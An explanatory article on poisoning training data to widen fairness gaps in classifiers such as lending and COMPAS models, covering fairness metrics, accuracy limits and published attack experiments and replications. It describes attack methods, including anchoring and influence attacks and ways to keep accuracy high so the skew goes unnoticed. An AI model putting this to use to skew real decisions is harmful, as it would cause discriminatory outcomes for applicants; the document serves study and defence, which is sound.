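# Data poisoning attacks on fairness: why more poison eventually costs the model its accuracy

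## Poisoning attacks on fairness and how their effects are measured

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine learning model's training data to change what the model does. A lender, for example, might train a model on its past loans and add applications that brokers pass on or answers to an online survey of borrowers. Anyone who can submit records to those outside sources has some influence over the model without touching the lender's computers. If enough of the submitted records show women failing to repay, the lender may start refusing women who would have repaid, although nobody at the lender chose that policy.

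The lender's model is a classifier, which sorts each case into one of a few classes, here "approve" and "refuse". The lender fits it to training data, which contain past applicants' details and a label showing whether each one repaid, and then checks it on test data, which are labelled cases not used in the fitting. Sex is the sensitive attribute in this example, meaning that it divides people into the groups being compared. Deleting it from the model's inputs gives limited protection, because occupation, income and address often carry much of the same information. A poisoner can add, remove or change training records. Researchers who study these attacks keep the test data clean, so they report the damage to decisions about genuine applicants.

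Most research on poisoning has concerned attackers who want the model to make more mistakes. A fairness poisoning attack is a change meant to widen the difference in how a model treats groups. The attacker changes the training data or, in federated learning, the model update that a participant sends to a server, which combines updates from participants who keep their own data. The idea is fairly recent. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) described one such attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. When Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) designed two families of attacks later that year, in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, it was the only earlier one they knew of.

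### Measuring unequal treatment

Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. A positive prediction is an approval, and a positive label means the applicant would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| – of these, approved | 54 | 28 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| – of these, approved | 16 | 6 |
| All approvals | 70 | 34 |

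Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label. The model is right about 78 people in group A (54 approvals and 24 refusals) and 82 in group B (28 and 54), or 160 out of 200, so its accuracy is 80%. Group B gets more accurate decisions even though it gets fewer than half as many approvals, so a lender that compared only the groups' accuracy would miss the gap in approvals. Papers often use the term "utility" for how well a model does its ordinary task, and they usually measure it as accuracy on clean test data.

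The statistical parity difference (SPD), which some papers call the demographic parity gap, is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

SPD = |P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)| = |0.70 − 0.34| = 0.36.

Statistical parity difference (SPD) does not depend on the true labels. The groups' base rates, the shares whose true label is positive, are 60% and 40%, so a model that made no mistakes would still have an SPD of 0.20.

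Two other measures take the labels into account. The true positive rate is the share of repaying applicants whom the model approves, which is 54/60 = 0.90 in group A and 28/40 = 0.70 in group B. The gap between these rates, 0.20, is the equal opportunity difference. The false positive rate is the share of non-repaying applicants whom the model approves, which is 16/40 = 0.40 in group A and 6/60 = 0.10 in group B, a gap of 0.30. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, so here it is 0.30. An error-free model would score zero on both measures.

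Papers use the abbreviation EOD for different metrics. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use it for the equalized odds difference, while Mehrabi and colleagues use it for the equal opportunity difference. The model in the table would have an EOD of 0.30 under the first definition and 0.20 under the second. Solans and colleagues instead average the true positive and false positive gaps, which would give 0.25.

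Disparate impact compares the same approval rates as the SPD, but as a ratio. Group B's rate divided by group A's is 0.34/0.70, or about 0.49, where 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio is usually judged by the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under the guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. The model in the table is well below 0.8, and the error-free model would also be below it, with a ratio of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

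The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the US consumer finance regulator, provides that the main credit discrimination statute does not authorize disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral-looking policies that fall disproportionately on a protected group without a legitimate rationale. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's notice, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organisations sued to stop it on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced on behalf of some of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal, now with the White House, to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. The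 dispute matters for poisoning because a lender whose model was skewed by an outsider did not intend the result, so the obvious claim to bring against it is one about effects. The dispute does not change how the ratio is calculated, and the ratio remains a common way to describe a model.

Chan and Tong show that the SPD and the equalized odds difference both reach their maximum of 1 when the model's predictions depend only on group membership, so that it approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. The equal opportunity difference is then also 1, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.

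One weakness of the three differences is that they have no sign. An attacker who wanted to favour group B would have to close the existing gap before opening one in the other direction, and measured fairness would improve until the gap closed.

### Why lower accuracy need not mean a wider gap

The table also shows why an attack on accuracy can fail as an attack on fairness. Crude poison that made the model reverse one decision in ten at random, regardless of the applicant's group, would lower accuracy from 80% to 74%. It would also lower the SPD from 0.36 to about 0.29, because random errors pull both groups' approval rates towards 50%.

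Different poison could instead make the model approve the six repaying applicants in group A whom it used to refuse, and refuse six repaying applicants in group B whom it used to approve. The model would still make 40 mistakes, so its accuracy would stay at 80%, but the SPD would rise to 0.48 and the equal opportunity difference would rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared their attack with an established attack on accuracy on three datasets. The accuracy attack was very effective at raising the error rate but poor at widening fairness gaps. Solans and colleagues also found that a generic attack designed to raise the error rate affected fairness much less than their own attack did.

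### What "20% poison" can mean

Researchers report the amount of poison in at least four ways, so the same percentage can describe very different attacks. Suppose the lender has 1,000 genuine records, half from each group, with the base rates in the table. Of these, 200 are records of group B applicants who repaid.

| "20%" of what? | What the attacker does | Poison share of all records |
|---|---|---|
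| Clean samples | adds 200 records | 16.7% |
| All samples after the attack | adds 250 records | 20% |
| An eligible subgroup | relabels 40 of the 200 group B repayers | 4% |
| Participants in federated learning | controls 2 of 10 lenders | depends on how much data the two hold |

The first line uses the poison ratio (ε), which is poisoned samples divided by clean samples. The second uses the poison share (α), which is poisoned samples divided by all training samples. When the attacker adds samples, one converts to the other by

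α = ε / (1 + ε).

At ε = 0.1, poison makes up 9.1% of the training set, and at ε = 1 it makes up 50%. The difference between ε and the poisoned share hardly matters when ε is small, but at ε = 1 a reader could easily take "100% poison" to mean that no genuine data remain, when half of the training set is still clean.

Both Mehrabi and colleagues and Chan and Tong use ε for the poison ratio. Chan and Tong describe their method as injecting "a small fraction" of crafted points, but in their main comparison of attacks they set ε = 1, or one poisoned sample for every original one. An outsider who supplies half of a lender's training data is a much more powerful adversary than one who submits a few false applications, so results at that level are best read as a stress test. Solans and colleagues instead use ε for the tolerance in the four-fifths rule, which they write as a ratio of at least 1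 − ε, with ε set to about 0.2.

Solans and colleagues also report that their attack's behaviour changes at "about 20%" poisoned samples, but they don't say whether this is a percentage of the clean data or of the whole training set. Poisoned samples would make up 16.7% of the training set in the first case, while the ratio of poisoned to clean samples would be 0.25 in the second. The difference is modest, but it makes any comparison with another paper's turning point imprecise.

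The last two rows of the table are harder to convert to a share of all records. A share of a subgroup can be converted only if the paper gives the subgroup's size, and a small share of all records can still be a large share of the data on one group. A share of participants could correspond to almost any share of the data. Two of ten lenders might hold 2% of the records or 60%, and their influence also depends on how the server combines updates.

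### What attackers want and what they know

Some attackers want to widen the fairness gap without reducing accuracy. Someone who profits from skewed loan decisions needs the lender to use the model, and the lender may never deploy it if accuracy drops in testing. Chan and Tong design their attack around these two goals, and they note that it stays hidden only if nobody is monitoring fairness for the targeted group. The attack by Solans and colleagues has the same goals.

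Other attackers are willing to harm both accuracy and fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of an adversary who wants to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. This adversary has no reason to hide the damage, and a drop in accuracy would embarrass the agency further. One of the two attack families in their paper has an adjustable weight between accuracy damage and fairness damage, so it can serve either kind of attacker.

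Harmful training data can come from an insider, or arise without any attacker. Solans and colleagues mention a developer who samples the training data in a discriminatory way and annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour. They suggest using their method to estimate the worst damage that a limited number of wrong labels could do, whoever introduced them.

Attackers with the same aim can differ in what they know about the target. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, including the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change in a poisoned sample would alter the trained model, and adjust the sample accordingly. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the target model, so they train a surrogate, design the poison against it, and rely on the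 poison also working on the target. The black-box attacker in Solans and colleagues never queries the real model but does have data from the same distribution as the real training set, which is still a substantial advantage. The broker in the lending example might have such data, having seen thousands of similar applications, but an anonymous survey respondent probably would not.

The effect carries over to some models better than others. Solans and colleagues designed poison against logistic regression, a simple model that weights the inputs and separates the classes with a straight boundary. The poison also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but less well against decision trees and random forests, which split the data using a series of yes-or-no questions.

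Chan and Tong assume an attacker in between, who has the lender's actual training data but uses only the predictions of a surrogate model. The attack can therefore be used on models whose response to small changes can't be calculated. They report that it works on decision trees, where the earlier attacks they tested had little effect or narrowed the gaps. Part of that advantage may come from access to the training data, which few outsiders would have.

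### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public datasets. COMPAS holds the criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and models use it to predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years. German Credit describes loan applicants by 20 attributes, from which the model predicts whether each is a good or a bad credit risk. Drug Consumption contains personality scores and demographic details, and the model predicts whether someone has ever used cocaine. Adult comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

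Mehrabi and colleagues and Chan and Tong both use gender as the sensitive attribute in COMPAS, Drug Consumption and German Credit. In Chan and Tong's versions, the share of positive labels already differs between the groups before any attack: 65% against 53% in COMPAS, 64% against 46% in Drug Consumption, and 36% against 27% in German Credit. They define the advantaged group as the one with more positive labels, but that group does not always have better outcomes. About 30% of their German Credit records are positive, which matches the share of bad risks in the dataset, so the "advantaged" group there appears to be the one with worse credit.

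German Credit is also very small, with only 1,000 records. The usual split leaves 200 for testing, so one changed decision moves accuracy by half a percentage point. In Chan and Tong's version, only around two dozen test cases in the smaller gender group would have a positive label, and changing the decision on one of them can move that group's true positive rate by about four points.

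## How much accuracy a larger gap between groups must cost

How hard it is to get a skewed model past an accuracy test depends on how wide a gap between groups the attacker wants. Two short calculations show why. Both rest on published results, but neither comes from a published paper. The first gives the smallest loss of accuracy needed to widen the gap of a model that is already as accurate as its inputs allow. The second gives a limit that no classifier can beat, even one that starts out making no mistakes.

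Both calculations depend only on a model's final predictions, so they apply equally whether the gap comes from poison, biased records or careless sampling. They do not show how much poison is needed to produce those predictions, and a real attack can easily reduce accuracy by more than the minimum.

### Why a small gap is cheap

Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case is positive and compare it with a threshold. Accuracy is highest with a threshold of 1/2. A lender using that threshold approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

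Suppose the lender instead approves 100 applicants who each have a 45% chance of repaying. About 45 of those approvals would be correct, whereas about 55 refusals would have been, so the lender makes about 10 fewer correct decisions. If each applicant had a 5% chance of repaying, it would make about 90 fewer. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*. Reversing the best decision about a person whose probability of repaying is p reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0 at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1.

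The way to widen a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to start with the borderline cases, approving more of them in group A and refusing more in group B. This amounts to lowering group A's threshold and raising group B's.

Take two groups of equal size, and let the probabilities in each range evenly from 0 to 1. With both thresholds at 1/2, the model approves half of each group and is right 75% of the time. Now move group A's threshold down by δ and group B's up by δ. The approval rates become 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ, so

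SPD = 2δ.

The model has reversed its decision for a share δ of each group. The cost of a reversal runs from 0 for people right at the old threshold to 2δ for those furthest from it, and averages δ. Each group therefore loses δ × δ, and

accuracy = 0.75 − δ².

| Threshold shift δ | SPD | Accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 74% | 1 point |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 68.75% | 6.25 points |
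| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25 points |

The first 0.2 increase in SPD lowers accuracy by one point, but raising SPD from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by nine, because by then the only decisions left to reverse are those the model made with near-total confidence.

Real probabilities aren't spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the loss of accuracy still rises faster as the gap widens. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each applicant, whether to use the most accurate model or a very unequal one. On average, this gives half the extra gap for half the loss of accuracy. The most accurate way to reach that halfway gap must do at least as well as the coin toss, so the first half of any widening never loses more accuracy than the second half. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves the equivalent result for developers who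 are trying to shrink a gap, which is that each further reduction loses more accuracy than the last. It also shows that separate thresholds for the groups are the most accurate way to reach a given gap. An attacker trying to widen the gap faces the same problem with the sign reversed.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold should move further. In the formula that Zeng and colleagues derive for SPD, each threshold shifts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. One reversed decision moves the approval rate by a full point in a group of 100, but by only a tenth of a point in a group of 1,000, so it makes sense to reverse decisions in the smaller group whose probabilities are further from 50%. If one group in the example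 above made up 19% of the people instead of half, an SPD of 0.5 would lower accuracy by 3.8 points instead of 6.25. An SPD of 1 would still lower it by 25 points, because the model would have to ignore the probabilities in both groups.

Dai and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by reversing borderline decisions on real data. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of a positive label in German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health (184,308 health records). They then reversed the decisions that sacrificed the least accuracy until the two groups' positive rates were equal. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. Someone opening a gap rather than closing one would reverse different borderline decisions, so the losses may not match exactly. They also reversed decisions person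 by person, which ordinary training might not be able to reproduce. Their figures are best read as showing how little accuracy a model needs to lose for a moderate change in SPD, not what an attack would achieve.

The curve depends on the dataset. Sharma and colleagues estimate it from predicted probabilities and group membership alone. They use one part of the data to set the thresholds and the rest to measure error and unfairness. On Adult, with probabilities from logistic regression, their estimated curve had lower error than every fairness method they compared it with, as a best case should. A lender could use the same approach with the sign reversed to estimate how wide a gap might come with, say, a one-point drop in accuracy.

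### A limit that applies to every classifier

A model with better inputs than the one above would have more accuracy to lose, so we next work out what happens to a perfectly accurate model.

Suppose a group has base rate p and the model approves a share r of it. If r is larger than p, there aren't enough repaying applicants to fill the approvals, and at least r − p of the group must be wrong approvals. If r is smaller, at least p − r must be wrong refusals. Either way the group's error rate is at least |r − p|. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this and use it to show that equal approval rates must cause errors when base rates differ. The same inequality covers gaps that are too wide. If w is each group's share of the population, then

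accuracy ≤ 1 − w_A |r_A − p_A| − w_B |r_B − p_B|.

The lender's two groups are equal in size and have base rates of 60% and 40%, so an error-free model would have an SPD of 0.20. Every further 0.1 of SPD lowers the highest possible accuracy by at least five points. The lender's model is 80% accurate, so its SPD can't be above 0.60.

When the groups differ in size, the gap can widen with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In the COMPAS training data that Chan and Tong use, the smaller group has 1,095 people and a base rate of 65.48%, and the larger has 4,676 people and a base rate of 52.61%. An error-free classifier has an SPD of 0.129. Widening the gap takes the fewest mistakes when they are all about the smaller group. Suppose the classifier gives a positive prediction to all 1,095 of that group's members, including the 378 whose label is negative, and classifies everyone else correctly. The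 positive rates are then 100% and 52.61%, so the SPD is 0.474. The 378 mistakes are 6.55% of all 5,771 people, so accuracy is still 93.45%, even though the classifier no longer distinguishes between members of the smaller group.

Beyond that point, a wider gap requires wrong negative predictions in the larger group. Each extra 0.1 of SPD then lowers accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 1.9 before. At an SPD of 1, accuracy falls to 50.8%, worse than predicting "positive" for everyone.

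These figures are for an attacker who favours the smaller group, which already has the higher base rate. An attacker who wanted to harm that group would first have to cancel out the difference in base rates, and reaching an SPD of 0.474 in that direction would lower accuracy by at least 11.4 points.

The 6.55-point route also raises the overall share of positive predictions from 55% to nearly 62%, which somebody might notice. Keeping the overall share fixed is more expensive. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a paper about data that people randomise to protect their privacy, contains a formula for the best classifiers whose overall positive rate matches the data. Their loss of accuracy is the change in SPD multiplied by

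2 n₀ n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)²,

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. The paper uses the formula for gaps narrower than the one in the data, but the arithmetic works for wider ones until a group's positive rate reaches 0% or 100%. For COMPAS the multiplier is about 0.31, and an SPD of 0.474 costs 10.6 points.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, map every combination of usefulness and gap that is possible for given group sizes and base rates. They focus on small gaps, where they find that the limit on accuracy is unlikely to matter except for models that are already extremely accurate. The finding bears on discrimination claims, in which a firm might argue that it couldn't close the gap without losing accuracy. The COMPAS figures are consistent with this finding. Removing the gap entirely would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by 2.4 points,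 so the limit is irrelevant to any model below 97.6%. At very wide gaps, the same kind of limit falls to accuracy levels that ordinary models reach, so it constrains an attacker.

### What an SPD of 1 does to accuracy

If the SPD is 1, one group's positive rate is 100% and the other's is 0%, so a person's group completely determines the prediction. Let S be the sensitive attribute, equal to 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the other, Y the true label, and Ŷ the prediction.

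The converse is the result of Chan and Tong mentioned earlier. If Ŷ = S, then P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = 1 and P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = 0, so the SPD is 1. The same probabilities hold among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels, so the equalized odds difference is also 1 as long as both labels occur in both groups.

The accuracy follows in one more step. A prediction is right when Ŷ = Y, and here Ŷ = S, so

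accuracy = P(Y = S).

That expression does not depend on the features, the type of model or how good the model was before the attack. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, a perfect classifier could keep 90% accuracy at an SPD of 0.2, while the realistic classifier has 74%. At an SPD of 1, both have 50%.

The group sizes and base rates that Chan and Tong give for their three datasets are enough to calculate the limits for each.

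| | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group's share of people | 31.9% | 49.8% | 19.0% |
| SPD of an error-free classifier | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Highest possible accuracy at SPD 0.5 | 87.1% | 83.9% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy at SPD 1 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy of the better constant prediction | 70.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% |

All of these assume that the model favours the group with more positive labels, which loses less accuracy than favouring the other group. On German Credit and COMPAS, a model with an SPD of 1 is less accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. An attack that did this would be hard to hide, and in Chan and Tong's own tests the largest gaps came with large losses of accuracy.

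A model can reach an SPD of 1 only if it can identify everyone's group. The classifiers that Chan and Tong attack can do this because the sensitive attribute is one of their inputs. A model without that input would have to infer each person's group from the other features. It would get some people's groups wrong, so its SPD would normally stay below 1.

### Why the choice of metric matters

The COMPAS classifier that gives everyone in the smaller group a positive prediction, and classifies everyone in the larger group correctly, is 6.55 points less accurate than a perfect classifier. How unfair it is depends on the metric. Its SPD is 0.474, which is moderately unfair. Its false positive rate is 100% in the smaller group and 0% in the larger one, so its equalized odds difference is 1, the highest possible value. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so its equal opportunity difference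 is 0, which is perfectly fair.

An equalized odds difference of 1 therefore does not show that the model sorts people purely by group, and accuracy may still be high. Even an equal opportunity difference of 1 need not lower accuracy drastically. A model that rejected all 717 people with positive labels in the smaller group and classified everyone else correctly would lose 12.4 points of accuracy.

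An identity in the proofs of Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, shows how the metrics fit together. For approvals it becomes

r_A − r_B = p_A (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the lender's original table the three terms are 0.6 × 0.2, 0.4 × 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.6. Each happens to equal 0.12, and together they make up the SPD of 0.36.

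The last term is what would remain if both groups had group B's error rates. It can't be larger than the base-rate gap, which is 0.20 for the lender. Any SPD beyond that has to come from unequal error rates, so the equalized odds difference is at least the SPD minus the base-rate gap. The COMPAS classifier shows that no similar guarantee holds in the other direction.

The choice of thresholds alone can also equalize one fairness metric while leaving a gap in another. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) considers a classifier for which the same combinations of true and false positive rates are available in both groups. When base rates differ, thresholds that equalize the approval rates leave the error rates unequal, and vice versa. An auditor who checks only one of these could miss a gap in the other.

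### When a wide gap costs little

One could object that unfairness need not reduce accuracy, and plenty of research supports this. Models with almost the same accuracy can make quite different decisions. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives the example of two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases. They could disagree on up to 20% of cases if they make their mistakes about different people. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a way to find the range of group gaps among models that perform about equally well, which includes unfair models as well as fair ones.

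The earlier exchange of wrong refusals between the lender's two groups also left accuracy unchanged. An exchange can do this only if the model wasn't making the best use of its inputs, or if the people involved were borderline cases. Even then, the limit of 0.60 for an 80% accurate model applies.

The objection is strongest for small groups. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can stay low while a minority group suffers a large error. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, errors on its members can't lower overall accuracy by more than two points, even if an attack takes the model from judging all of them correctly to judging all of them wrongly.

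A model also loses no accuracy by reproducing a gap that already exists in the labels, but it would have to make mistakes to close that gap. In the extreme case, which Zhao and Gordon also discuss, everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does. A perfectly accurate model then has an SPD of 1.

For the three benchmark datasets, the objection fails once the SPD gets close to 1, because P(Y = S) is between 51% and 62%. This depends on the larger group containing many people with each label, as it does in these datasets, where its base rate is between 27% and 64%. Many real lenders have far fewer defaults. Suppose 95% of applicants in each group would repay, and the smaller group makes up 2% of the total. A model that refuses everyone in the smaller group and approves everyone else has an SPD of 1, the maximum, and is right 93.2% of the time. Approving everyone would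 be right 95% of the time, only 1.8 points more.

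## What happened in experiments as more poison was added

The limits on accuracy show how little accuracy a model has to lose for the gap between groups to become wide. Real attacks can reduce accuracy much more. Five research teams have trained models on increasing amounts of poisoned data and measured the gap, and four of them also reported accuracy. The gap usually widened as the poison increased. Accuracy was less predictable, and in one study it partly recovered at the highest amounts of poison.

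### A steady attack and an erratic one

Solans and colleagues treat poisoning as one problem nested inside another. The lender trains a model on the clean records plus the poison. The attacker adjusts the features of a poisoned record, within the range found in real records, so that the resulting model scores as high as possible on a measure of unfairness over a separate set of clean cases. For loan approvals, that measure is

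L = Σ ℓ(approve) over the disadvantaged group + (n_d / n_a) × Σ ℓ(refuse) over the advantaged group.

Here ℓ is a loss that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the decision in brackets. The group sizes n_d and n_a give both groups equal weight. L therefore rises as the model refuses more disadvantaged people and approves more advantaged ones.

This measure doesn't include people's true labels, so it has no term for accuracy, even though Solans and colleagues wanted to preserve it. Maximizing the measure would produce a model that sorts everybody by group, and that model's accuracy is only P(Y = S), the share of people whose label matches their group. If accuracy holds up, it is probably because the clean records still outweigh the poison in training.

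The first experiments tested the attack on ten artificial datasets of 2,000 samples each, averaging ten runs per dataset. On every dataset, the attack lowered accuracy moderately and widened the gap between the groups. The poisoned models wrongly approved more people in the advantaged group. They also wrongly refused fewer people in the disadvantaged group, which narrowed the gap slightly, but the extra wrong approvals had a larger effect.

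The test with varying amounts of poison used COMPAS records on 6,167 people. Both kinds of error now widened the gap between the groups. As more samples were poisoned, the model made more wrong positive predictions for the advantaged group and more wrong negative ones for the disadvantaged group. This trend held throughout for the white-box attack, which was designed with full knowledge of the target and had a fairly modest effect on accuracy. The black-box attack, designed against a surrogate model, had similar effects until about 20% of the samples were poisoned, after which its results became noisy. Some of the resulting models were more unfair, but accuracy also fell drastically, and Solans and colleagues thought a defender could easily notice the drop.

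The idea that fairness poisoning goes wrong at around 20% comes from this result, a single observation from one plot of one dataset. Solans and colleagues give the number of runs for their artificial data and for a later test on other types of model (five), but not for this curve, so a few unlucky runs might explain some of the noise.

The type of model may also be a confounding factor. In the artificial-data experiment, the white-box target was logistic regression and the black-box target was a support vector machine. If the COMPAS experiment used the same pair, the two curves differ in model type as well as in what the attacker knew.

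### Anchoring and influence attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues tested larger amounts of poison, with ratios (ε) from 0.1 to 1, on the German Credit, COMPAS and Drug Consumption datasets. Their two families of attack affected accuracy differently.

An anchoring attack picks a real person with a negative label from the advantaged group in the clean data, then adds poisoned records that resemble that person but have a positive label. In the disadvantaged group, it picks someone with a positive label and adds similar records with a negative label. A model fitted to the combined data then tends to favour people like the first target and reject people like the second. The random version picks its targets by chance. The non-random version picks the person who resembles the largest number of others with the same group and label, so that the poisoned records affect as many people as possible.

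An influence attack starts with one positive sample from the advantaged group and one negative sample from the disadvantaged group, copies them, and repeatedly moves the copies in whatever direction does the most damage. Mehrabi and colleagues define damage as

L_adv = ℓ_acc + λ ℓ_fairness.

The first term is the model's ordinary loss, so increasing it harms accuracy. The second is the covariance between group membership and how far each person is from the model's decision boundary, counted as positive on the approval side:

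ℓ_fairness = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i),

where z_i is person i's group, z̄ is the average of z, and d(x_i) is the signed distance. It increases as one group moves towards approval and the other towards refusal. Because it uses distance, it can increase without a single decision changing, for example if people who were already approved move further from the boundary.

The weight λ sets how much the attacker values damaging fairness relative to damaging accuracy. At low values, the influence attack behaved like an ordinary attack on accuracy, and higher values widened the fairness gaps. Changing λ had a strong effect at ε = 1 and a much weaker one at ε = 0.1, since a small amount of poison can't do much damage to either fairness or accuracy.

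At low λ, the attacker is trying to reduce accuracy anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in accuracy under this attack comes from widening the gap. In the main comparison, with λ set to 1, the influence attack widened the gaps more than any other attack tested, including one based on the measure of damage that Solans and colleagues used. Mehrabi and colleagues put that measure into their own procedure, so the comparison was not quite a test of the earlier attack.

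The influence attack, as Mehrabi and colleagues formulate it, also has an unrealistic advantage because the attacker chooses the poison by its effect on the test set. A broker submitting false applications would not have the test set, so the attack's results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest anchoring for attackers who want to keep accuracy fairly high. They acknowledge that anchoring sometimes harmed accuracy more than they intended in their own experiments, but they consider a large loss unlikely on real-world datasets. This conclusion is odd because their experiments used three real-world datasets, and it is the claim about accuracy that most needed independent testing.

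### Three attempts to reproduce the results

Three teams tried to reproduce the findings in 2022, and they reached different verdicts.

Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the original paper's results from its text alone and found it difficult even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they got similar results, which supported three of the paper's five main claims. They also found that using a different rule for when to stop the attack changed how effective the attacks were.

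The stopping rule matters because both attacks run in rounds, each of which produces a new poisoned dataset and a new model. One round might produce a wider gap but lower accuracy than another. The published outlines don't specify a final round, so two teams could run the same attack with the same ε and report different results because they kept models from different rounds.

A replication with the same title was more favourable. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, confirmed most of the original claims and published errata and explanations for the rest. They also set out to check the claim that anchoring hardly affects performance, but the conclusions on their conference poster don't mention it. They conclude there that both attacks harm fairness more than earlier attacks did, and that an attacker can use λ to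 control how much the influence attack affects performance. They also found that reversing the sign of λ could reduce a bias already present in the data.

The third attempt was *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’* (Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues, 2022). The journal, ReScience C, marks failed replications with "[¬Re]".

The replications reasonably support the claim that these attacks can widen fairness gaps, though one of the three failed, which suggests that results may depend heavily on details of the code. The best-supported claim about accuracy is that λ controls how much the model loses. None of the three main verdicts covers how much anchoring reduces accuracy. A later paper that used anchoring as a baseline gives better evidence on that.

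### One poisoned record for every clean one

Chan and Tong's Proportional Fairness Attack pushes the model towards predicting "positive" for everyone in the advantaged group and "negative" for everyone else. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find people whose predictions don't yet fit that pattern. The attacker then adds copies of their records with labels changed to match their group, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the process until the poison budget runs out. A separate calculation determines which group each batch should come from.

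Adding 1,000 such records to the lender's 1,000 genuine ones is powerful because it makes group membership a strong predictor of the label. The genuine data contain 500 people from each group, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels. If the attacker adds 500 repayers to group A and 500 defaulters to group B, those shares become 80% and 20%, so group membership alone predicts the label correctly for 80% of the combined records. At ε = 0.1, the shares are 64% and 36%, close to those in the clean data.

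Chan and Tong prove that, with unlimited poison, a strategy of this kind makes a naive Bayes classifier sort people purely by group. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The proof requires that, after poisoning, the two labels are equally common and features other than group are no longer related to the label. Chan and Tong don't say how much poison is needed.

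They varied ε up to 1 and generated 100 candidate poisoned datasets for each attack. For their own attack, they kept the candidate with the best combined score for unfairness and accuracy. They also tested a version that chose records by true label instead of by the surrogate's predictions. The two versions performed similarly at small ε. As ε grew, the version using predictions produced wider gaps, and on COMPAS it also caused considerably more errors.

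Their main comparison is at ε = 1. Each cell below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in SPD.

| Model | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0, +0.273 | −40.5, +0.776 | −41.9, +0.776 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5, +0.782 | −24.4, +0.787 | −28.1, +0.768 |
| Decision tree | −21.5, +0.637 | −20.5, +0.575 | −30.6, +0.775 |
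| Nearest neighbours | −18.5, +0.152 | −24.9, +0.672 | −4.4, +0.114 |

The equalized odds difference reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve cases, while no anchoring attack reached 1 in any of the twelve. But accuracy fell by an average of 27 points, and by more than 18 points in eleven of the twelve cases.

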